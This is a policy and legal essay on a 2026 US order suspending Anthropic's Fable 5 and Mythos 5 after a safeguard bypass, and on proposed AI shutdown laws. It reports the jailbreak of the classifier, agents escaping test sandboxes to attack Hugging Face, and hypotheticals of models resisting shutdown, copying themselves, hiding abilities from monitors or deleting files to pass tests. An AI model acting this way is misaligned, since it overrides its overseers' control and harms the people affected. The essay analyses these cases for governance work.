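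Anthropic tuned Fable's classifier to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a user who got slightly past the limit would still be some way from anything dangerous. Many users complained that the limits were too broad. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the US government, the UK's AISI, private firms and the company's own staff had tested the safeguards for thousands of hours in total without finding a "universal" bypass, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic had warned at launch that probably no model could resist every bypass attempt.

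### From release to withdrawal and back

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. Rasser (2026) writes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that Amazon's chief executive took the findings to the Treasury secretary, and that the government issued its order at the end of a 24-hour scramble.

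At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. "Until further notice", the company needed a licence to provide either model to any foreign person anywhere. The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* adds that he threatened civil and criminal penalties. The restriction covered foreigners living in the United States, unless they were permanent residents, and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

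Lutnick had not forbidden Americans to use the models, but Anthropic cut off everyone because it had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time.

Anthropic technical staff met Commerce Department officials on 15 June. On 26 June a second letter allowed a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. The letter did not mention Fable 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations while Anthropic negotiated access for its other partners.

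### Two accounts of the danger

The government disclosed no specific national-security finding, so its side of the story comes mainly from David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out Sacks's account. According to Sacks, a partner trusted by both sides had demonstrated a bypass that, in his view, could make the model work as a cyber weapon. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw Fable, and Anthropic refused because it preferred to keep selling its product. An unnamed White House official told Politico that the order was a last resort after hours of begging.

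Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and had revealed a few minor software flaws that were already known. It said that officials had given it only verbal evidence, and that other public models could find the same flaws without any bypass. By 30 June it had run fuller tests, in which Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws as Fable. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, a fact that Anthropic's first statement had left out. Every model the company tested, at least eight in all, could write such code too.

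Anthropic ran these tests itself, and it had a great deal of money at stake. But more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made much the same argument in an open letter, and the government published nothing to rebut it. If the tests are right, the order did not stop foreign attackers from doing anything described in the Amazon report, because they could already do it all with Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model they could download.

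Officials did not have all these results on 12 June, and they may have feared that somebody would extend a narrow bypass into a broad one. Loveless gives the best defence of their decision in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, arguing that if a bypass might put dangerous abilities in foreign hands, the cautious course is to stop access first and settle the technical merits later. That is a good argument for a pause of a few days, but it weakens with each day that officials have the evidence and don't explain what is wrong with it.

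### How export law reached a chatbot

Lutnick's authority depended on several steps.

1. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences for exports of civilian technology that has military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the detailed rules.
2. An export can happen without anything leaving the country. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country.
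3. BIS can impose a licence requirement on one company by writing to tell it so. This "is informed" letter takes effect at once, without the public notice and comment that a new regulation usually needs.
4. Lutnick cited two grounds for the letter. One is a power to set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other covers items that might be diverted to military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.
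5. Using a model over the internet must itself count as an export or a release. Otherwise the letter could not reach ordinary users.

The first three steps are well established. BIS regularly uses such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* points out. But BIS had never used one to bar every foreigner from a product. The fourth step is strained because it relies on a rule about Chinese and Russian military intelligence to cut off users elsewhere, such as programmers in Canada.

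The fifth step is the most doubtful. Someone who uses Fable sends text to Anthropic's servers and gets text back, while the model's parameters stay on the servers. BIS advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* notes that all three opinions are still on the bureau's website. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing controls did not cover it.

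The government could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, which means asking the model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this to how the same rules treat object code, the form of a program that computers run and people mostly cannot read. A skilled engineer can sometimes, with much labour, use object code to reconstruct the readable source code that programmers write. Yet giving a foreigner object code inside the United States is not a deemed export. It is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should count for more.

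Rozenshtein also suggests that the model's answers could themselves count as controlled technology if they contain information needed to develop or use items such as hacking tools. That could justify controls on some answers, but Lutnick's letter covered the models as a whole and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help to make. His authority was strongest over foreign employees who handle the models' parameters, and those employees were among the people Anthropic might need to repair the safeguards.

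### What Executive Order 14,409 did and did not authorise

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It told agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary arrangement for early government access by 1 August. The director of the National Security Agency would use the test to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Under the arrangement, developers could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

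The order did not give anyone power to stop a model. Section 3(c) provides that nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licence or prior approval for new models. But section 5 leaves agencies' existing legal powers untouched, so the order did not prevent Commerce from using export law. Anthropic could fairly complain that the administration had promised a voluntary system and then imposed a licence, but it could not have sued over this because the order creates no rights that a company could enforce in court.

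Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) judged that the classified test was almost certainly unfinished when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. If so, officials stopped a model for being too dangerous before they had settled how to measure that danger. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that Congress consider how such an action affects companies' willingness to cooperate with a voluntary system.

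### Five tests of an emergency power

| Question | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Was there a stated trigger? | Lutnick cited a rule about military intelligence, but no facts that met it | In form only |
| Did the government publish reasons? | The letter was private and gave none, and the department declined to comment after Bloomberg obtained it | No |
| Was the scope proportionate? | A report about one model's safeguards led to a worldwide bar on two models | No |
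| Was there independent review? | None before the order took effect; a customer sued 11 days later | No |
| Was there a condition for ending it? | Anthropic could apply for licences, but the letter set no end date | No |

The lack of a published standard for triggering such an order did the most damage, because nobody could tell whether the government was treating companies alike. Officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. Since the Pentagon was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic, some observers suspected retaliation. Rasser considers the suspicion reasonable but beside the point, because even officials with sound evidence need a fair way to test that evidence. A published standard would also have protected the officials, who could have cited it to defend the order.

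The order's scope is hard to defend even on the government's account of the facts. Mythos 5 already lacked some of Fable's safeguards and was available only to selected partners, so a way to bypass Fable's safeguards was not an obvious reason to take Mythos away from those partners. If Anthropic refused to act on a serious warning, officials had a reason to compel it to act, but they could have ordered a repair by a deadline or restricted only Fable.

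The government's own review came late. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the Commerce Department, examined both the original safeguards and the improved ones. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, Commerce's own experts thought well of the safeguards whose weakness was the apparent reason for the order, and it would have been useful to ask them before issuing it.

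On 18 June, four members of the House sent Lutnick twelve questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"* (2026), a letter from the Office of Rep. Liccardo. They asked what evidence he had, whether other models had the same abilities, who would decide when access could return, and whether the department had followed the notice and consultation procedure that the 2018 Act sets for controls on emerging technology. Under Bruce Ackerman's scheme for emergencies, opposition legislators would already have had the documents, but these members could only request them from the official whose decision they were questioning.

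### What defenders and customers lost

The order took a strong defensive tool from the people Project Glasswing was supposed to help. American partners lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks, and many foreign partners lost it for longer. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the loss stunted the cyber capabilities of allies around the world. Anthropic's account gives no figures for delayed repairs or missed intrusions, so the size of the harm is unclear. Other Anthropic models stayed available, which must have reduced the harm.

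Some of the order's drawbacks remained after it ended. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts harmless programming work more often. Programmers who use Fable to fix ordinary bugs now get more refusals in exchange for protection against something that, according to Anthropic's tests, weaker models can also do.

Customers with no part in the dispute suffered too. Legion, a start-up that makes software for lawyers, was building Fable into its products and employed developers in Canada. It told a federal court that losing the model was making its business less viable.

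### Why the government reversed itself

The main legal pressure came from Legion's lawsuit, filed on 23 June. The company argued that the order exceeded the authority granted by any statute that might support it. It also invoked the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to clearly authorise decisions of great economic or political importance. But the government lifted the controls a week later, and Anthropic's timeline of the restoration includes no court decision. Legal doubts may have made officials more willing to settle, though there is no direct evidence of this.

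Both sides were under strong commercial pressure. Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public at a valuation above $900 billion, and had just withdrawn a product from what it described as hundreds of millions of people. The government, in Rozenshtein's view, had to worry that a long ban would shake confidence in the American AI industry. This pressure probably explains the quick result, and a small developer with few customers might have waited much longer for it.

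Anthropic and the government negotiated the terms for lifting the controls. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick credited "significant progress" in the talks and a commitment by Anthropic to work with the government on standards and releases. When he lifted the remaining controls, he said the company had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate on future models and report malicious activity. Anthropic's list of commitments includes early government access to its most capable models, staff to help test them, and a large allocation of computing for government research. Some of this extended nearly two years of existing work with the government, and Anthropic had already called for a legal power to block unsafe models. Even so, officials obtained through an emergency order much of what the executive order had told them to seek on a voluntary basis.

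Access did come back in stages tied to evidence, which is worth copying. Perez (2026) notes this in *The Law of Stop* and adds that existing rules for stopping AI almost entirely neglect this kind of return. A shutdown order is also easier to undo than a database or a police drone, because the company can switch the model back on.

The licence requirement was in force for 18 days, but the bargain may last longer because Anthropic's published commitments have no end date. Other companies could also see what might happen if they refused a government request. On 26 June OpenAI complied under protest when the government asked it to limit its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, and it did not release the model generally until 9 July. The government did not need to send OpenAI a letter under export law. Lutnick also kept the legal claim behind the first letter, since he still treated access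 to a model as an export when he exempted Anthropic's partners on 26 June.

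## Proposed emergency powers over AI systems

Few AI laws give anyone the power to stop a system that is already running. Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, and found that only seven have binding requirements about stopping a system. None fully settles how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when the system may run again. American state laws require AI companies to report, assess or disclose risks, but don't let officials halt anything.

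Perez also studied about 1,400 incidents in which AI caused harm. Two language models from different companies classified the incidents independently, under rules he had fixed in advance, and he kept 1,213 for the analysis. In about 80% of them, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible, cases of harm to people's information, the economy or society mostly lacked legal authority or a suitable institution, while cases involving physical harm or AI agents mostly lacked the technical means. A law that gave officials authority would therefore do little about agents unless it also required companies to build systems that can be stopped.

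These figures are rough. If somebody stops a system before it does harm, the case may never enter a collection of harmful incidents, so the 80% probably overstates how often people fail to act in time. Whether somebody could have stopped a system is also a judgement about something that didn't happen, and two language models trained on similar text may get it wrong in the same way.

An emergency law for AI has to account both for officials who fail to stop a dangerous system and for officials who stop a useful one. Both errors are possible even with a simple stop button. In February 2026, a man became trapped at the bottom of an escalator in a Massachusetts station, and people passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked button beside them. He died ten days later. But stopping an escalator suddenly for no reason can injure the people riding it. Perez uses the example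 to argue that stopping a machine depends as much on who may act, and on what evidence, as on engineering.

### Three proposals

The American proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), which Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The details below come from Lieu's published draft, dated 13 July.

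Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* describes the British proposal, an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill by the Labour MP Alex Sobel. Control AI, which campaigns for stricter regulation, and 11 MPs, including Conservatives, backed it. The government had not endorsed it at the time of the article, in spring 2026, and amendments without government support rarely become law.

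California's proposal is a set of recommendations for future bills. The state's Government Operations Agency published them on 18 November in *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, after taking advice from four outside experts. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) presents them as an answer to federal inaction. In September 2024, however, Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". Legislators can introduce new bills from 7 December, according to CalMatters, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with them to put "real shutdown authority into law".

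| | US AI Kill Switch Act | UK amendment | California report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A "covered incident" has occurred, such as an AI system resisting shutdown or causing 10 deaths | A catastrophic risk to lives, essential services or national security | A grave danger that the developer cannot or will not contain |
| Decision-maker | Secretary of homeland security, after consulting two other officials | Secretary of State | State officials |
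| Range of orders | Any proportionate action, from suspending one account to complete shutdown | Shutdown of an AI system or a datacentre | Immediate shutdown, as a last resort |
| Notice | None required before the order; the company then tells users where practicable | As much as possible to the datacentre operator | None reported |
| Penalties | Up to $20 million a day for defying an order | None reported | None reported |
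| Reconsideration | By the secretary, if the company asks within 48 hours | None reported | None reported |
| Court review | Federal appeals court in Washington, if the company files within 60 days | High Court | Available, but the order stays in force meanwhile |
| Report to legislature | Required, with no deadline | None reported | None reported |
| Expiry | None | None reported | None reported |
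| Conditions for restarting | None | Measures to reduce the risk, and monitoring for incidents | None reported |

### Who and what the proposals cover

The American bill would apply to few companies. Developing the AI system must have required more than $100 million worth of computing power, at the market price of cloud computing. The company must offer the system to outsiders and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Personal, academic and non-commercial uses would be exempt.

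But the secretary of homeland security would have to update these definitions every year by issuing a rule. The bill lists factors to consider, including the burden on small businesses, the system's military or biological uses, and any other factor the secretary thinks relevant. The official who issues the orders would therefore also decide who has to obey them, and could extend the power to small developers that Congress had meant to leave alone.

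The trigger is too narrow in some respects. A covered incident must already have occurred, so the secretary could not act on strong evidence that a model was about to attack a power grid unless the model had already caused another covered incident. The bill also excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents were taking a test when they attacked Hugging Face. They had escaped from their sandboxes, so they were hardly in a controlled environment, but a company in OpenAI's position could argue that the test was still running. One more sentence in the bill would close this gap, which may exist because Lieu's draft was written eight days before OpenAI's statement about the attack.

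The trigger is also very broad, covering any AI system that pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, however little harm results. A programming agent that deleted a customer's files to make a test pass might qualify. So might a model that hid one of its abilities from a monitoring program, though researchers could have trouble telling such a model from one that performed badly. After such an incident, the main limit on the order would be that it must be proportionate.

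California's report proposes a better trigger for a temporary power because it gives the developer the first chance to act. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reports that the state would intervene only in exceptional cases, such as a threat to life or a major cyberattack, when the company is unable or unwilling to contain the danger. Under that rule, officials would have had to ask Anthropic to fix its safeguards before issuing an order like the one in June. Officials reportedly did ask, but the two sides dispute what happened next, so such a law should also require officials to make the request in writing and set a deadline.

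### What officials could order

The American bill allows for much milder measures than a shutdown. A company would have to be able to stop a system from answering requests, cut off all its users, or suspend one account or pattern of use. When writing the detailed rules, the secretary would also have to consider slowing the service, removing individual abilities, and returning to an earlier version. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* notes that the company would carry out the order itself and the department would not get direct access to its servers.

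Suspending single accounts is the mildest of these measures for the public, but the easiest to abuse. The secretary could name an account as posing a risk of a covered incident, of breaking the law, or of violating the company's terms of service. An order would have to follow a covered incident and be proportionate to it, but the bill does not expressly require that the account played any part in that incident. The account could belong to a newspaper or an opposition campaign.

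The British amendment would apply to datacentres as well as AI models. Datacentre operators would have to install equipment for switching off AI systems and practise using it regularly. A minister could then stop a dangerous model without knowing who made it. However, a datacentre may also process a bank's payments and store a hospital's records, so an order to close one could do more damage than the AI.

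Al Bayan reports that California would require companies to prepare shutdown plans with their cloud providers and have independent experts test them periodically. The plans would cover stopping a training run, disabling agents and restricting access. The experts would also check that a model could not resist being switched off or copy parts of itself to other servers. These requirements address the technical gap that Perez found for agents and give no official a new way to interfere with users.

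California also proposes a power to cap the use of AI to design more powerful AI. Companies would have to disclose how much computing they use for automated research, and the state could limit that research if it threatened catastrophe. Unlike an emergency order, this power doesn't depend on an incident and has no obvious end point. Legislators should therefore treat it as permanent regulation and debate it separately from emergency orders.

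### How an order would end

Under the American bill, a company could object to an order in two ways. Within 48 hours, it could ask the secretary who issued the order to reconsider, but it would have to keep obeying in the meantime. The secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order, without asking the secretary first. The court could probably suspend the order while it considered the case, but the bill sets no deadline for the court.

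Only the company can ask for either kind of review. In June, a customer, the legal software start-up Legion, sued over the loss of Fable 5. Under this bill, Legion would need another legal basis to sue, even though customers may have more reason to complain than a company that wants to stay on good terms with the government.

The secretary would have to report to Congress on each order, including the finding behind it, the actions ordered and the company involved. This would improve on what happened in June, when the government cited a bypass of Fable's safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding. But the bill sets no deadline for the report, doesn't require its publication and gives Congress no vote. It also exempts from freedom of information laws any non-public information that companies submit. That keeps trade secrets and unrepaired flaws confidential, but it could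 make it hard for outsiders to check whether the secretary's finding was true.

The American bill sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions under which a company may restart its system. An order would last until the secretary withdrew it or a court struck it down. Disobeying an order would ruin all but the largest companies, since fines at the maximum rate would reach $500 million in 25 days, equal to the yearly revenue at which the bill starts to cover a company.

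Computer Weekly's account of the British amendment and the accounts of California's report by CalMatters and Al Bayan also mention no expiry date. The British amendment at least specifies what operators must do to resume, although somebody still has to judge whether they have done it. California's orders would stay in force while a company challenged them in court. That is sensible for a few days, because a company could otherwise keep a dangerous system running by suing. Without an expiry date, though, a slow court case would keep the order in force for months.

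### The hospital case, hour by hour

The hypothetical attack on hospital computers, in which nobody knows for four days whose AI agent is responsible, shows how these powers might work.

In the first hour, none of the three powers helps, because nobody yet knows that AI is involved. Hospitals that can work on paper do so.

At **hour 6**, technicians find signs of an agent. In the United States, the secretary can issue an order only to the company "at issue", and nobody knows which company that is. The bill lets the secretary demand documents and testimony, so officials could start by asking each large developer for its logs. In Britain, a minister could close the datacentres most likely to be hosting the agent, but some of them may hold the hospitals' backup records. California cannot judge whether a developer has failed to contain its system until it knows which developer to ask.

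**Hour 24.** Suppose engineers at an AI company now notice that agents from an internal test have been contacting hospital networks. Fast reporting would help more here than any power to give orders. Under California's report, the company would have 48 hours to report a critical incident, and only 24 if a catastrophe seemed imminent. The state would know by the end of the third day, or the second if the company recognised that the danger was that serious. The American bill would allow 15 days, so the company could lawfully say nothing until day 16.

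**Hour 96.** If nobody has come forward, investigators finally trace the agent, and what officials can do depends on what they find:

- The agent escaped from a company's test. The company will probably stop it as soon as it learns the truth. If it refused, California's power would fit the case exactly. The American secretary would have to overcome the exclusion for testing, and perhaps also the objection that the bill covers systems offered to outsiders and this one was still unreleased.
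- Criminals were paying to use a model on its developer's servers. The developer can close their accounts in minutes. If it would not, the American bill might not apply, because the criminals intended the attack and could count as the system's operators.
- A hostile state was running an open-weight model on its own machines. There is no company to order. A British minister could switch off a datacentre in Leeds, but the state would more likely use one at home.

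Suppose a developer has refused to act, and at the end of day 4 the American secretary orders it to shut its model down completely. Hospital technicians in three cities are using the model to rebuild their records. The company has until the end of day 6 to ask for reconsideration, and the secretary has until the end of day 11 to reply. The company can go to court until day 64. The order stays in force even if the hospitals recover on day 10. A British datacentre could reopen once its operator had put the required safeguards in place. In California, the company could sue at once but would have to keep the model off until it won.

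In most versions of the case, a company can take the useful steps by itself, and the state's role is to find out quickly which company that is. The power to compel matters when a developer refuses. A company may refuse because it doubts the evidence or fears losing customers, but the need for compulsion is much narrower than the phrase "kill switch" suggests.

### Who would hold the power

The US homeland security secretary would act through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps to protect civilian networks, and would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. Consulting them may reveal that the case for an order is weak, but neither could block the order. The president appoints all three officials and can dismiss them, so the president would still hold the power even though they share the work.

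In October 2026, Gizmodo reported that President Trump had chosen Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a new "Super Intelligence Force". The AI Kill Switch Act predates the Force and gives it no role, but Clayton would be one of the two people the secretary must consult. If Congress later gave the Force the power to issue shutdown orders, the same person would supply the intelligence about a threat and decide what to do about it. Rome separated these roles by having others decide whether the city needed a dictator.

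A British Secretary of State has to answer questions in Parliament and can be sued in the High Court. The amendment would give datacentre operators notice so that they could sue in time, but it promises only as much notice as possible, which may be none in a real emergency. Parliamentary questions also put little pressure on a prime minister with a large majority.

California's power would reach far beyond the state, because several of the largest AI companies are based there. A governor could shut down a model that hospitals in Ohio depend on, and voters in Ohio would have no say. CalMatters notes that Newsom is widely expected to run for president. A governor in that position would have a reason to look tough on an unpopular company.

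Giving two governments separate powers to stop an AI system makes it more likely that one will act when action is needed, but also that one will act wrongly. If each had a 5% chance in a given year of stopping a system without good reason, and their mistakes were independent, the chance of at least one such mistake that year would be nearly 10%. Adding a second government protects against abuse only if both have to agree.

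### Findings, ratification and scope

The legal scholar Kevin Frazier has proposed three limits on such emergency powers: independent findings, ratification within 14 days and limited scope. Each would fix a weakness in the American bill.

Requiring independent findings would prevent the secretary from being the only judge of whether a covered incident had occurred. But if officials had to wait for those findings before acting, they might lose the first day of an attack. It would be better to let the secretary act at once and have the order lapse after, say, 72 hours unless an outside body confirmed the evidence. That body could work quickly only if it already knew the model. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed in September 2026 that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, and Sam Altman committed OpenAI to the same arrangement, according to Perez. Such evaluators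 could check a claim about a bypass or an escape within hours.

However, evaluators may depend too much on the companies. Rif Saurous of METR told the California Senate that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI laboratories so that the laboratories will keep working with them. California's report suggests that the state might assign auditors to companies, and that it should license auditors and revoke the licences of those who lack independence or skill. This would shift influence over auditors from the companies to the state. An auditor whose licence depends on the state may hesitate to find that a shutdown order was a mistake. Assigning licensed auditors at random would help, as would giving control of licences to a body that has no part in issuing orders.

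If nobody acts, an order continues under the American bill but should end under Frazier's rule, which requires ratification within 14 days. The June order lasted 18 days and would have needed a vote on 26 June. By then, Commerce would have had to give Congress reasons or let the controls lapse. If the statute made every order temporary and required a new law to extend it, the rule would also survive *INS v. Chadha*, which stopped Congress from ending emergencies by its own vote alone. Any further extension could then require rising majorities, as Ackerman proposes.

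Having Congress vote on one company's product carries its own risks. The company could lobby to end the ban and its rivals to extend it, and members would have to judge technical evidence that few of them understood. Fourteen days is also a long time for a small firm whose only product is switched off. These are good reasons to have an expert body review each order first, so that Congress votes only on the few still needed after two weeks.

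Limited scope means that an order should cover only the model, ability or accounts involved in the incident. The American bill's proportionality requirement has a similar aim, but the secretary would be the first to interpret it. A clearer rule would require officials to explain in writing why each milder measure had failed or would fail. Under such a rule, Commerce would have struggled to justify restricting Mythos 5 as well as Fable 5 in June.

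### A review agency and published criteria

A permanent agency set up by statute could reconsider orders, a task the American bill leaves to the secretary. Its staff would need security clearances, enough technical skill to repeat the government's tests and the power to overrule an order within days. Customers as well as developers should be able to appeal to it. It would also keep a record of past orders, which would show whether the government treated similar models alike.

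Such an agency would be weaker if the president could dismiss its members at will. Legislators could reduce this danger by letting the opposition appoint some members. The agency might also come to share the outlook of the officials it dealt with every week. That is harder to avoid, but requiring the agency to publish its decisions, with secret details removed, would let outsiders notice if it never ruled against the government.

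If the criteria were published, companies would know in advance what could lead to an order. The American bill sets thresholds of ten deaths and $100 million in damage. California law defines a catastrophic risk as an event that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in theft or damage through a cyberattack or an autonomous system. Such numbers are hard to apply until a disaster has happened, so criteria for prevention would have to refer to tests, such as whether a model can break into a defended network of a stated kind without help. The tests would need frequent revision, because a capability that seems alarming when a threshold is set could be available in a free, downloadable model within a year.

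Test-based criteria would also have dealt with Anthropic's main complaint in June, that other public models could do what Fable 5 had done. If eight models cross the same threshold, officials must either restrict all eight or explain why they are treating some differently.

Amodei has called for governments to have the power to block the deployment of dangerous models, with protection against favouritism. Anthropic took the same position during the dispute, asking for a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Blocking a model before its release does less harm to customers than withdrawing it afterwards, because nobody depends on it yet, and it gives officials more time to test their evidence. But this power would require developers to submit every powerful model for inspection, so it would be larger and more permanent than an emergency order. It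 also would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which came from a company's internal test.

Anthropic stands to gain from rules that it can afford to follow and smaller rivals cannot, so its support for such a power is not strong evidence that the power is wise. Officials could best guard against favouritism by publishing the results for every model they test, including those they allow. A developer that had criticised the government could then compare how officials treated its model with how they treated the model of a rival owned by a friend of the president.

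### Attacks that move faster than orders

One objection to shutdown orders is that officials are too slow. During an intrusion in July, OpenAI's agents took about 17,600 recorded actions over four or five days, or two to three a minute on average. If an order had taken six hours to arrive, they would have taken around 1,000 more actions at that pace. They would have taken many more while officials worked out where to send the order, because Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing its source, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents only days later.

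The objection is right about the first hours of an attack. A company's own monitoring has to handle those, using a preset rule that cuts an agent off when it contacts a network outside its test. Perez would create a legal duty to maintain the ability to stop an agent at each point where someone could halt it. Congress set a precedent in 1893, when it required railways to fit trains with brakes that the engine driver could control. Lawsuits could also push companies to stop attacks quickly, since a company that expects to pay for them has a reason to do so. In the week of the California report, the state's attorney general sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents.

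Stopping an agent may also take more than one order. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that there is no red button for powerful AI, because it runs across many computers, and that researchers don't know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them. Suppose copies of an agent are running at ten sites, each with a 95% chance of shutting down its copy in time. If the sites succeed or fail independently, the chance of stopping all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. A single surviving copy might be able to restart the others. Perez therefore wants emergency authority over both the developer and the underlying infrastructure, and fallbacks that work without AI in case a stop fails.

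An emergency order can still be useful after the first day. If an attack lasts for days, there is time to issue one. An order could also keep a developer that has stopped its agents from restarting them before anyone knows why they escaped.

### Defenders who lose their tools

A shutdown can hurt defenders more than attackers. The technicians in the hospital case would lose their model, while an attacker using an open-weight one would carry on. The American bill only partly addresses this danger. The secretary must consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when writing the general rules, but an actual order need only be proportionate to "the nature and immediacy" of the incident. The secretary could meet that test without considering how the order would affect defenders.

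Congress could fix this by requiring the secretary to weigh the effect on defenders before each order and to exempt hospitals, power companies and others who are repairing damage. The list of exempt users would have to be ready before an attack, because nobody could check thousands of applications during one. It would also need protection against favouritism, since a place on it would be worth a great deal. To limit the harm to defenders, an order should normally begin with the accounts or abilities involved in the attack. Companies could keep an earlier version of the model ready for everyone else, as the bill suggests they might have to.

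### Models beyond recall

Emergency orders cannot recall open-weight models. According to Al Bayan, California's report acknowledges that models already running on independent outside servers are hard to disable. The American bill applies to companies that earn at least $500 million from selling access to their models, so it would not cover a gang that downloads a model and runs it privately. As open-weight models catch up with the most advanced models, shutdown orders will cover a shrinking share of the systems that attackers can use.

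The British approach reaches further because every model has to run on some machine, and a minister could switch off a datacentre whatever model it hosted. But the power would not cover datacentres abroad, and it would not stop an attacker whose model fits on a few machines in a warehouse. Extending it to smaller computers would require the state to know what each of them was doing, which would bring back general surveillance. It seems wiser to accept that shutdown orders work mainly against frontier models on their developers' servers, and to rely on repairs and backups against attacks that use other models.

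This limit is also a reason to make the powers temporary. An order against a frontier model is useful only while no similar model is freely available. If orders had an expiry date, officials would have to check, before renewing an order, whether attackers could already download an equally capable model.

### A switch in the wrong hands

Any way of shutting down AI quickly is also a target. If criminals could forge an order or reach the equipment that carries it out, they could disable the AI systems of every hospital and bank at once. The British amendment creates more of this risk than the American bill, since it would put shutdown equipment in datacentres throughout the country. Attackers might also trick officials into ordering a shutdown by planting evidence that a defender's model had gone out of control.

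Some precautions against false orders take little effort. An order could require signatures from two officials in different departments, and the company could confirm it through a separate channel before acting. Regular drills, which the British amendment requires, would show whether people could tell a false order from a real one. Making orders expire quickly would limit the damage from any false order that got through.

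Officials who misuse the switch are harder to guard against, because their orders are genuine. One important strength of the American bill is that the department has no direct access to a company's servers, so a person at the company has to read the order and carry it out. An employee who sees that the order names a newspaper's account can refuse, call a lawyer or tell a member of Congress. California's report would extend legal protection for AI whistleblowers to contractors and former employees, which would make it easier to resist or report such an order.

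The need to respond quickly works against this safeguard. If Congress decided that people were too slow, it could require companies' systems to obey any properly signed order automatically, within seconds. That might save a power grid from an agent that had escaped, but it would also remove the last person outside the government who could refuse. Systems should therefore stop automatically only in response to technical signs of an attack that the company has agreed to in advance, such as an agent leaving its test environment. A person at the company should still handle any order that relies on an official's claim.

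## Checks on the AI that the state itself uses

An employee at an AI company can refuse to carry out an unlawful shutdown order. A government that runs its own AI in tax offices, police stations and barracks may have nobody in that position. The proposed shutdown laws would not help, because they let officials stop companies' AI but don't specify who can stop the officials' own. Other checks are needed for that. One is a supplier's refusal to allow certain uses, which a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon tested in 2026.

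### AI that refuses unlawful orders

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents with government power should be loyal to the officials they work for, but only within the law. Such an agent would refuse an illegal order. The paper contrasts it with an "AI henchman", which would obey the law only when breaking it was likely to get its boss into trouble.

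Language models can already read statutes and judgments, so developers would not have to translate each law into code. An agent could look up the rules that apply to an action and judge whether the action would break them. GPT-5 scored almost 20 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 on LegalBench, a test of legal reasoning, as O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues note in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026).

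Software lacks some of the reasons human officials have to disobey. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of a president who orders a special forces unit to kill a political rival. The soldiers have a legal duty to refuse and could go to prison for obeying. Nobody can imprison an AI agent, and one trained only to be loyal would have no other reason to refuse.

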